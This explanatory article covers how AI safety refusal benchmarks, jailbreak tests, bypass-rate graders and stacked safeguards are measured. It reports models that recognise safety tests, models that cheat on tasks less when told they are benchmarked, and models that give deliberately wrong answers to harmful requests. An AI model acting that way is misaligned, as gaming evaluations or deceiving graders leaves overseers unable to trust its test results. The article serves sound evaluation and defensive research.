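The index launched alongside a taxonomy that Artificial Analysis developed with Nvidia and Microsoft. The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. So far, the index covers only four of the 15 risk types that the taxonomy gives as examples: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Malicious use of tools is among the types left for later.

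Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. It wanted to begin with "near universally condemned harms with no legitimate use". This is a sensible place to start, because people who disagree about the right answers will also disagree about the score. But the description fits child safety better than hacking, since security teams attack their own systems with permission. A high score on the index also doesn't show how a model handles the omitted harms, which may be the ones models handle worst, given the 24.3% for privacy and impersonation.

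The score is a weighted mean of two rates: the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The refusal rate gets more weight because the harms are so serious. If it had two thirds of the weight, for example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refuses 75% and answers 90%. A hospital's IT department and a children's charity might reasonably prefer different models. A model that refused everything would still score 67, so the two rates are more useful than the combined score.

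The index also counts refusals, so its results are not bypass rates.

### Comparing open and proprietary models

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, the online addresses that customers' programs use to reach a model. It runs open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on local computers without safety classifiers. The aim is to simulate what a motivated attacker would face. Leaving out the classifiers is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model has no reason to install them.

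The comparison can therefore help show which models would refuse such a person, but not which developer trained its model better, because the results for proprietary models may include requests blocked by filters. Suppose two developers have identical models that refuse 80% of harmful requests. One releases the model's files, and the other offers the model online behind a filter that stops half of the remaining requests. The measured refusal rates would be 80% and 90%. To separate the two effects, a reader needs to know whether the model or the service around it refused each request.

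A bank that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters can't judge its risk from the index either, and would have to test the whole system. The index may also understate the risk from open weights, because someone who has the files can alter the model, and a list of prompts doesn't measure how well the model still refuses after that. A result from a company's API also may not apply to its consumer app, which may have different safeguards.

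One remedy is to test an open-weight model with and without a filter. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows this because it works on both bare models and systems with moderation filters, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*.

### AILuminate and its jailbreak benchmark

AILuminate has two main parts. The safety benchmark sends harmful requests without trying to bypass the model's safeguards. The jailbreak benchmark uses the same harm categories and grading rules but adds jailbreak attacks, or tricks to get a model to break its rules.

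| | Safety benchmark | Jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 12 | The same 12 |
| Hidden prompts | 12,000 private and 12,000 public per language | Attack techniques are publicly known |
| Languages | English, French and Chinese | English, with Chinese and Hindi in development |
| Input | Text | Text, or text with an image |

AILuminate's 12 categories cover far more than the four risk types in the Artificial Analysis index. They include violent crime, hate and privacy, and the prompts represent two kinds of user, malicious and vulnerable, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). In a coverage table, AILuminate would fill many rows but leave some columns empty. MLCommons says the benchmark supports only single-turn conversations and therefore excludes harms, such as bias, that need a longer context or repeated interactions. Cisco, which sells AI security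 products, also notes that AILuminate and other widely used benchmarks are single-turn by design. Cisco suggests manually reviewing any model whose bypass rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between test regimes.

The jailbreak benchmark reports a resilience gap, which is the difference between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. MLCommons tested 39 models, and all of them scored lower under attack. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. If one model falls from 98% safe to 88% and another from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap but is much less safe. The attacks also circulate publicly, so developers may already have trained their models against them, which makes a small gap weak evidence that a model would resist a new attack.

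Those results come from version 0.5, a draft. Version 0.7, from February 2026, sets out a method for choosing the attacks. MLCommons (2026) argues that results from ad hoc collections of attack prompts are hard to defend, for example to an auditor, and proposes starting from a taxonomy of attacks instead. In effect, this would split the "disguised" column of a coverage table by kind of disguise, so readers could see which kinds the testers had tried. The method covers single-turn attacks but not long conversations.

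### Prompts that do not test the rule

A filled cell is useful only if answering its prompts would cause the harm named in the row. Specialists in testing call this content validity. Chouldechova and colleagues audited a set of ten "political activities" prompts that plainly lacked it, because only one prompt clearly broke the policy the set was meant to test. A system that refused that prompt and answered the other nine would be following the policy quite well, but the test would give it a bypass rate of 90%.

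The prompts came from a set of 160 that Chu and colleagues wrote, with ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the models answered between 31% and 52% of the set, and between 80% and 94% in some categories, including adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the prompts and found a simpler explanation for these high rates than the models being very unsafe. The adult content category included requests that a model has no obvious reason to refuse, such as tips on using adult dating apps and an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

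To audit a prompt set, the tester writes next to each prompt the rule that an answer would break. Two or more reviewers who know the policy then judge each prompt independently, before seeing any system's responses. The tester removes the prompts that the reviewers consider harmless and reports results with and without the borderline ones. If the ranking of two systems depends on the borderline prompts, the systems probably differ more in how they interpret the policy than in how safe they are.

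Prompts can also be too obvious. SimpleSafetyTests is an older set of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and hardly anyone would say that a system should comply with them. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones. The same is true of a set of 995 prompts on Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page. People wrote those prompts in live attempts to break an earlier model, and newer models get the same prompts unchanged. Passing such a test is now a minimum standard, and a system that fails it has a serious problem.

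### Matched harmless prompts

Some tests check for false refusals with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, an older set of 450 prompts, pairs requests like this with unsafe ones that look similar. A system that refuses both or answers both does badly. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page marks this set as saturated too. OR-Bench (the "OR" stands for "over-refusal") serves a similar purpose, and the Artificial Analysis index includes a version of it.

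Lookalike prompts mainly test whether a system overreacts to alarming words. A system can pass them and still refuse a virologist's legitimate questions, so testers also need harmless requests at the same technical level as the harmful ones. These are harder to write because specialists may disagree about which of them a safe system should answer. They therefore need the same kind of audit as the harmful prompts. If some are actually dangerous, a system that rightly refuses them will appear too cautious.

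Every cell that contains harmful prompts should also contain harmless ones. In the invented example, the developer might respond to the failures in Hindi by blocking every Hindi message that mentions self-harm. The bypass rate in that cell would fall to zero, but someone asking in Hindi how to support a suicidal friend would get no answer. Testing harmless prompts only in English would miss this problem.

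### Leaked prompts

Once a prompt set is public, developers can end up training new models on its contents, even unintentionally. A model may then learn to refuse the listed requests but still help with similar ones, so its score improves more than its safety does.

Models may saturate a benchmark because they have learned its prompts or because they have become better at refusing blunt requests. Testers can check for learned prompts more directly with a set that has public and private halves, such as AILuminate. If both halves come from the same pool of prompts, a model should do about equally well on each. A model that does much better on the public half has probably learned those prompts.

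The usual defence is to keep prompts private. Companies whose models take the official AILuminate test get no advance access to its prompts or to the model that grades the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that draws its attacks from hacking contests, also keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data.

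Outsiders can't audit prompts they can't see. Chouldechova and colleagues found the faulty political prompts only because Chu and colleagues had published them. An organisation with a private set can reduce this problem by releasing a random sample and letting an independent reviewer see the rest. A private set may also not stay private, because testing a proprietary model through its developer's endpoint means sending the prompts to the developer's computers, where the company could in principle save them.

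Rotation deals with this by replacing prompts regularly. *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), an early ranking of models on safety and capability together, planned rolling updates for this reason. But the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the score may change even if the system hasn't. Testers can estimate the difference in difficulty by running both sets on the same version of a system when they switch.

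Some testers write fresh prompts for each evaluation. If a writer tries out prompts on one model and keeps those that work, the test will be unusually hard for that model. Scale Labs describes a set in which the writers composed 91.5% of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model. A staff member who had neither written prompts nor seen any model's responses then selected which ones to use. This procedure works well for keeping comparisons between models fair, but it can't ensure that the prompts cover the right harms.

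### Models that recognise tests

A model can detect signs of a test even in a prompt that has been kept secret. For example, a blunt request for a weapon, with no context or earlier conversation, is unlike most of what users send. If a model behaves differently on prompts that look like tests, its results may be a poor guide to how it behaves with real users.

The research group Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can detect when they are being tested (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months these models went from almost never showing such awareness to nearly matching American ones. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

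The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, although one might expect the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, improving its results if the stated objective was right and worsening them if it was wrong. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A wrong guess about the purpose of a test may therefore affect behaviour more than knowing that it is a test.

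A week later, a small experiment found a model that did react. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts as peralice gave Claude Fable models a task on which they were known to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from one task. The results may also be more consistent with the OpenAI findings than they seem, because the added line said the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which is a strong hint about its objective.

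Both experiments were about how agents carry out tasks, so they don't show how recognizing a test affects refusals of harmful requests. A model that classifies a prompt as a likely test might refuse more often to score well, or help more often because it treats the scenario as fictional and harmless. Filters probably don't reason about tests, but a filter trained on examples that resemble test prompts may catch those prompts more reliably than the untidy messages real users write.

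Rotating prompts and keeping them secret do little about this, because a new private prompt can look just as artificial as an old public one. Prompts modelled on real conversations, with ordinary context and typing mistakes, are more promising. The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track that difference for its agents.

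## Deciding whether an answer counts as a bypass

The grading rule alone can change a bypass rate several times over. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and sorts the answers into five kinds, following the categories in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026). The table uses invented counts and applies three possible grading rules to the same answers.

| Kind of answer | Number | Any answer except a refusal | Relevant harmful content | Help an attacker could use |
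|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70 | no | no | no |
| Irrelevant | 8 | yes | no | no |
| Relevant but too vague to use | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Detailed but wrong | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Detailed and correct | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bypass rate | | 30% | 22% | 7% |

A developer could honestly report any of these rates, so readers need to know which rule produced the number.

### What a grading rule has to settle

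The simplest rule is to count every answer except a refusal as a bypass, and for some subjects this is the right rule. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of child sexual abuse material and recipes for biological or chemical weapons. A model should not engage with such requests at all, so even a wrong answer is a failure. For most other subjects, the rule also counts many answers that would help nobody.

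A rule that checks for harmful content can go wrong because harmful language is not the same as harmful help. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that an abusive answer may contain nothing an attacker could use, while dangerous instructions can be polite.

Usefulness to an attacker is closest to what most people want to know, but also the hardest to judge. Graders that attempt it often break the judgment into parts. StrongReject, for example, gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

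The way partial answers are counted can change the bypass rate a lot. Wu and colleagues removed them from JailbreakQR, a set of 400 answers with human labels, which left 262. Counting the missing third as bypasses instead of failures would raise the bypass rate by more than 30 percentage points. Graders agree more easily if they have only two options. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which covers grading research reports, not safety, dropping the middle category raised agreement between people and model graders by about 20 points. But someone still has to decide what separates a bypass from a failure, and an attacker may be able to combine several partial answers into a complete one. It therefore makes sense to record partial answers separately, even if the main rate leaves them out.

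Confident but wrong answers are even harder to classify, because they look like successful bypasses. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes how some leading models answer harmful requests with content that sounds dangerous but is subtly incorrect. These answers fooled every grader in the study that looked only at the model's output.

Wu and colleagues collected 154 answers of this kind and ran five existing graders on them. The graders counted between 57% and 96% as bypasses. StrongReject counted the most, as expected of a grader that rewards convincing answers. The researchers' own method, which checks each step of an answer against web searches, still counted 42%. Some of these verdicts may be correct, because the models had chosen to answer dishonestly but nobody confirmed that each answer was wrong.

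They also applied their method to answers that four public benchmarks had labelled successful. It rejected between 22% and 51% of the samples from three benchmarks and none from the fourth. In another experiment, they reordered the steps in ordinary how-to instructions so that the instructions could not work. StrongReject's verdict changed for fewer than 2% of them.

Whether wrong answers should count as bypasses depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to test the safeguards, they should count, because they still got past every layer and a more capable model behind the same safeguards might have answered correctly. If the aim is to estimate harm, counting them exaggerates the danger. Testers can report figures with and without wrong answers if they record which answers were wrong.

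### Keyword rules, model graders and human experts

The cheapest grader to run is a keyword rule, which typically searches an answer for phrases such as "I can't help" and counts the answer as a bypass if it finds none. It always grades the same answer the same way, but it wrongly counts a refusal as a bypass when the refusal uses none of those phrases.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much grading affects the success rates reported by Garak, a widely used open-source program that sends attack prompts to a model and counts how many succeed. About 82% of Garak's built-in graders are rule-based. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They then regraded the same answers with a language model, Grok-4.1, so any difference in the rates came from the grading.

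The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the answers in six of them. To estimate which grader was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the answers in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed with Garak's default graders 72% of the time and with the model grader 89% of the time. They estimate that the choice of grader can shift a reported bypass rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is a worst case, which assumes that every disagreement in a category shifts the rate the same way.

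Agreement with GPT-5.2 only approximates accuracy. GPT-5.2 matched one of the researchers on 93% of 200 answers, a sample with only about eight answers per category. If the 7% mismatch holds throughout, the model grader is still more accurate than the default graders, since it would be right at least 82% of the time and they would be right at most 79%.

The rules did better in four categories, including one that checks whether a model repeats text from its training data, where an exact match is a sensible test. Replacing only the few worst default graders raised accuracy from 72% to 82% and added about 15 cents to the cost of a scan. Replacing all the default graders raised accuracy to 89% and added $5.25.

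Model graders also differ from one another. Mu compared six graders, using the same underlying language model for the five that needed one. The two that break the question into parts did best. On JailbreakQR, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers and StrongReject on 89.5%. Such figures can mislead when most answers are not bypasses. In a second set, only 73 of 330 answers were bypasses, so a grader that never found one would have been right 78% of the time. The grader from JailbreakBench, another public test, was right on 85.5%, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as bypasses were not.

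Wu and colleagues ranked the two leading graders in the opposite order. Using a different underlying model and leaving out partial answers, they measured an accuracy of 92.0% for StrongReject and 81.3% for JADES. A tester therefore can't assume that a grader's published accuracy will hold in a new setting.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers and hired labellers read 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 (22%) met the human standard, even though it included partial compliance and instructions that would not work. On a balanced subset, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. They would do much better on a normal mix of answers, because this sample leaves out most of the easy refusals, but a bypass rate is made up of flagged answers. Combining graders did not reliably fix the problem, because on some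 requests nearly all of them agreed and were wrong.

Human experts usually set the standard, but they are expensive and do not fully agree. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted pressure and 50 answers for how harmful they were. The specialists did not know which model had produced the text or how the automated grader had scored it. They agreed closely, although one was consistently stricter by roughly 7 to 12 points on a 100-point scale.

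The automated grader put the items in a broadly similar order to the experts, but scored them 24 points higher for the models' resistance and 18 points higher for the harm in their answers. Jin and colleagues therefore use it only to rank models. If a tester used its scores to count bypasses, the extra 18 points for harm could push many answers over the cut-off.

### Correcting a rate for grader errors

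A grader's true positive rate is the share of real bypasses that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. If *a* is the true bypass rate, the grader will on average report:

observed rate = true positive rate × *a* + false positive rate × (1 − *a*)

Solving for *a* gives:

*a* = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

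*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula that uses the results of an imperfect test to estimate how common something is.

In the earlier example with 200 goals, the measured per-attempt bypass rate was 1.2%. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bypasses and wrongly flags 0.5% of other answers. The true rate is then (0.012 − 0.005) / (0.90 − 0.005), or about 0.8%. If the grader instead catches only 70% of bypasses but never wrongly flags other answers, the true rate is 0.012 / 0.70, or about 1.7%. The second estimate is about twice the first, although both graders would be right on more than 99% of answers.

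False positives matter so much because bypasses are rare. In the 0.8% case, about 5 of the 12 flagged answers are false positives. A grader with a false positive rate of 1.2% would report the same 1.2% bypass rate for a system with no bypasses. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 600 answers that are not bypasses, all graded correctly, to show that the false positive rate is below 0.5%.

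Testers should measure these rates on their own answers. The lowest false positive rates in Mu's comparison were 3.9% and 5.8%, but the sets included many difficult answers. A test in which nearly every answer is a plain refusal would probably produce far fewer mistakes.

False positives are a bigger problem when each goal is attempted many times. With 100 attempts per goal and independent errors, a false positive rate of 0.5% alone would produce at least one false bypass on 39% of goals. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that used a very large number of attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction.

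The correction needs good estimates of the grader's errors. If the 70% above came from a check in which the grader caught 7 of 10 known bypasses, the Wilson interval for that rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The true bypass rate could then be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.0%, and this range doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of goals. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides confidence intervals for corrected rates.

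Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also becomes unstable if a grader flags real bypasses only slightly more often than other answers. The denominator is then close to zero, so a small error in either rate causes a large error in *a*. Finding another grader is better than correcting the results of such a weak one.

A result of zero can be almost meaningless if the grader misses most bypasses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in automated checks on transaction agents, where the grader reported a defect rate of zero. In the earlier example of 300 attempts without a bypass, the upper limit of 1% would rise to 5% if the grader caught only 20% of bypasses.

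### One grader, two systems

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the same grader is used for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true bypass rate of 50% and the grader is right on 80% of each system's answers, but the measured rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other. The figures below follow from their example.

| | System A | System B |
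|---|---|---|
| True bypass rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported bypass rate | 46% | 60% |

The grader flags more of everything system B writes. This could happen if B's refusals are long and discuss the subject before declining. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two graders often mistook a safe kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some attacks cause the same problem by making a model produce garbled or invented text that graders wrongly flag.

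Correcting both systems' results with one shared pair of error rates does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Fiedler tested this on models answering exam questions with known right answers. In biology, the shared correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. The tester needs error rates for each system, which means paying people to label answers from both.

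### Unstable and missing verdicts

A grader may also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of identical calls to one grader, made with a setting meant to remove randomness. The verdicts differed in 4.7% of pairs, so the researchers graded each distinct answer five times and took the majority verdict.

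Their grader, itself a language model trained to refuse harmful requests, also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A program that looks only for the word "bypass" could easily record these as safe, but a second grader from another developer classified 167 of them as bypasses. Counting them all as safe would have understated bypasses by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. The effect is large because most of the missing verdicts came from the strongest attack, which had produced the most harmful answers. The one defence that stopped that attack nearly every time had no missing verdicts for it.

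One of the researchers then read 618 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. Most were hard cases on which the five verdicts had split or the grader had given none. The grader's precision was 0.85, meaning that 85% of the answers it flagged were bypasses in the researcher's judgment. Its recall, or true positive rate, was 0.69.

The grader's precision is less impressive than it sounds because the annotator considered 80% of the sample to be bypasses, so flagging every answer would have given a precision of 0.80. The grader flagged 60 of the 124 answers that the annotator considered safe. The sample was deliberately hard, and only one person labelled it, giving the same label again on 93% of the answers they reread. Replacing the grader's verdicts with the annotator's raised bypass rates by up to 6 points.

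Here the automated verdicts understated bypasses, whereas in *A Coin Flip for Safety* they mostly overstated them. The studies used different human standards and samples, so they don't contradict each other. But a tester who has not checked a grader cannot assume that it errs on the side of caution.

### A workable procedure

The tester writes a rubric before anyone sees the answers. It defines a refusal, sets how much detail an answer needs to count as a bypass, and covers how to handle partial and wrong answers. Two people then apply it separately to a few dozen answers from a trial run and rewrite the parts they disagree on. If the attack uses a grader's feedback to improve its attempts, a different grader should produce the final verdicts, because the improved attempts may exploit the first grader's mistakes.

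Next, people who know the subject grade a sample, seeing the request and the answer but not the system, the attack or the automated verdict. When bypasses are rare, a simple random sample would contain hardly any, so it is more efficient to grade every flagged answer and a random selection of the rest, mixed together.

For example, if 12 of 1,000 answers are flagged, reviewers might read all 12 and a random 200 of the other 988. Suppose they confirm 8 of the flagged answers as bypasses and find 1 more among the 200. One in 200 corresponds to about 5 in 988, so the estimated total is 13 bypasses, or 1.3%. But finding 1 in 200 is compatible with 1 to 27 missed bypasses among the 988, which puts the overall rate between 0.9% and 3.5%. Reading more unflagged answers would narrow this range. The calculation works because the tester knows what share of each group the reviewers read. *Measuring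 the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a sample chosen for convenience can make a correction wrong.

The tester then estimates the grader's errors for each combination of system and attack type. Four systems and three attack types make 12 groups, so checking 200 unflagged answers in each would mean reading 2,400 answers. A tester who can't read that many could focus on the comparisons that will affect a decision and avoid ranking systems whose answers nobody has checked.

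Finally, the tester counts ungraded answers separately and reports the bypass rate twice, once with all of them as safe and once with all of them as bypasses. If the difference between the two rates matters, a second grader or a person should judge the ungraded answers. The tester should also count empty answers separately, because they are weak evidence of how often the model itself refuses. Jin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to comply with 23% of their harm queries, but only 3.5% of the queries received a written refusal. The other 19.5% came back empty, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the answer.

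## Experiments on stacked safeguards

The usual argument for stacking safeguard layers is that their miss rates multiply. If an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests and an output filter also misses 10%, the two together should miss 1%, and a third similar filter should reduce that to 0.1%. This arithmetic works only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a harmful request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

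### The correction for correlated failure

For two layers that check the same input, the exact share of harmful requests that gets past both is:

joint failure = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the layers' miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the layers fail independently, *ρ* is 0 and the combined miss rate is *p*₁*p*₂. If they miss exactly the same requests, *ρ* is 1 and the second layer catches nothing that the first misses.

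When both layers miss 10% of harmful requests, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the 1% that would get past independent layers, so 5.5% get through. In a test with 1,000 harmful requests, each layer would miss 100 in either case, but the number missed by both would be 10 if the layers were independent and 55 with this correlation.

The second layer is worth having, since it nearly halves the number of misses. But a developer who expected a 1% miss rate would underestimate the risk more than fivefold.

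Layers can have correlated failures even if they work in different ways. Suppose one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise, and each of two layers misses about 74% of the hard requests and 3% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% overall. Even if each layer misses hard requests at random, roughly 5.5% of all harmful requests get past both. Replacing one layer with another company's product would not help much unless the new one caught more of the hard requests.

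### How often real layers miss the same cases

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text. The layers check an agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. Yang compared a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules with four language models acting as judges. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the layers should have blocked.

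Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If they had failed independently, about 1.1% of these actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. That implies a correlation of about 0.43, close to the one in the invented example. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%, and only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, which is about the rate expected if the two failed independently.

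Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would do equally well:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two layers in the invented example, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth ln(0.055) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3 layers. In Yang's data, any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers and all four about 1.65, while the rules and one judge were worth about 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

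A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it improved the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but did not improve any stack that already had three judges, because the judges already caught the actions the new rules caught.

The results also depended on how uncertain verdicts were scored. One judge flagged 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those flags counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses, and the choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. Counting a flag as a catch makes sense only if someone will be available to review the action.

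Yang's results don't justify assuming that adding a rule layer doubles the protection. The rule layer missed 53% of a set of actions outside the rules' intended subjects. Nobody was trying to evade the layers in these tests, and an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Yang found no sign of correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish that they fail independently.

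Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares them on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get dangerous information. A probe of the model's internal activity and a separate classifier made errors that were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them had learned from similar training data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did, and used less compute. The few studies available suggest that layers using different evidence complement each other better than layers that read the same text.

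### Seven safeguards and three questions

Measuring correlation is harder when attackers prepare for the layer they face. The request that gets past one layer may look nothing like the one that gets past another, so separate attacks on two layers don't show how both would handle the same input. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore asked three questions:

1. Can an attacker who prepares for each layer separately reach the same harmful goals past all of them?
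2. Do the layers fail on the same input?
3. What gets through the assembled stack when the attacker prepares for all of it?

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 that refuses relatively few requests, and repeated the work on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size and age that refuses many more. An automated attacker, given the identity of the safeguard it faced, pursued 100 harmful goals. It typically evaluated about 720 candidate requests per goal before selecting one. The researchers ran everything three times with different random choices, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

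The table shows the results for each safeguard alone on Vicuna. The false refusal rates come from 100 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Bypass rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity at an early stage | 75% | 15% |
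| Anomaly statistic | Flags odd-looking text without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads the model's internal activity halfway through | 73% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text to which the model assigns a low probability | 72% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the request and follows the majority | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate model to classify requests and answers | 3% | 26% |

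The guard model provided nearly all the protection. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and results with the other five safeguards were indistinguishable from those with no safeguard. This was partly because the researchers had tuned the filters and probes to block only 1% of a set of ordinary instructions. The refusal prompt, however, turned away 39% of harmless requests and still stopped no measurable share of the attacks.

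### The no-defence control

For each pair of safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed calculated the correlation between the goals the attacker reached against one and those it reached against the other. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs without the guard model. By themselves, these figures would suggest that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But the researchers also ran the same attack three times on the model with no safeguards. Any two of these runs achieved largely the same goals, with an average correlation of 0.62, even though there were no safeguards to share a weakness. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.03 above this average, and the correlation between unprotected runs varied by 0.09 from pair to pair. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any particular pair of safeguards shares a weakness.

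Most of the agreement arose because some goals were easy to reach on Vicuna whatever safeguard surrounded it, and others were hard, as with the requests in the invented example. After the researchers accounted for how often the attacker reached each goal with no safeguards, the average correlation between pairs of safeguards fell by 71%. The safeguards were still not independent, so multiplying their miss rates would have been wrong.

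A similar control helped with the question about shared inputs. The researchers collected 800 final requests, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the bare model, and sent all of them to every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, but the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. Those two passed on the model's own answers, so they had a correlation of 1 with each other and also with no safeguard at all. Without the comparison to no safeguard, the correlation between them would have looked like the worst possible case of correlated failure.

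On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 requests, but the pattern of bypasses hardly differed from that of the undefended model because most of the blocked requests would have failed anyway. A layer's block rate can therefore overstate its protection, and measuring what the layer prevents requires a comparison with the undefended model.

### What the assembled stack let through

The full stack applied the seven safeguards in a fixed order, and any layer capable of blocking could stop a request. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the stack as a whole and compared the results with predictions based on the separate tests. Because the guard model was dominant, they also tested the other six safeguards as a stack.

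| Result on Vicuna | Six layers, no guard model | All seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate predicted by multiplying the separate rates | 14% | 0.4% |
| Bypass rate predicted from goals reached past every layer separately | 47% | 2% |
| Measured bypass rate | 57% | 2% |
| False refusal rate predicted from separate tests | 56% | 60% |
| Measured false refusal rate | 82% | 83% |

Multiplying the layers' individual bypass rates would have underestimated the six-layer stack's bypass rate by a factor of four. Counting only the goals that the attacker had reached against every layer when each was tested alone gives a much closer prediction, 47%, but this was still too low. The best single layer had a bypass rate of 65%, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about 7 points. The researchers also tested four two-layer stacks, and none did better than its stronger layer alone.

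Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between layers, but part of it is probably due to luck in the automated searches. A goal drops out of the prediction if any one of the six separate searches happens to miss it. By the formula for joint failure, two runs with no safeguards that each reach 74% of the goals, with a correlation of 0.62, would have only about 67% of the goals in common. That is a 7-point gap without any layers, and the gaps for the two-layer stacks were 7 to 9 points, so luck could explain most of them. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the separate tests would have thought the stack safer than it was.

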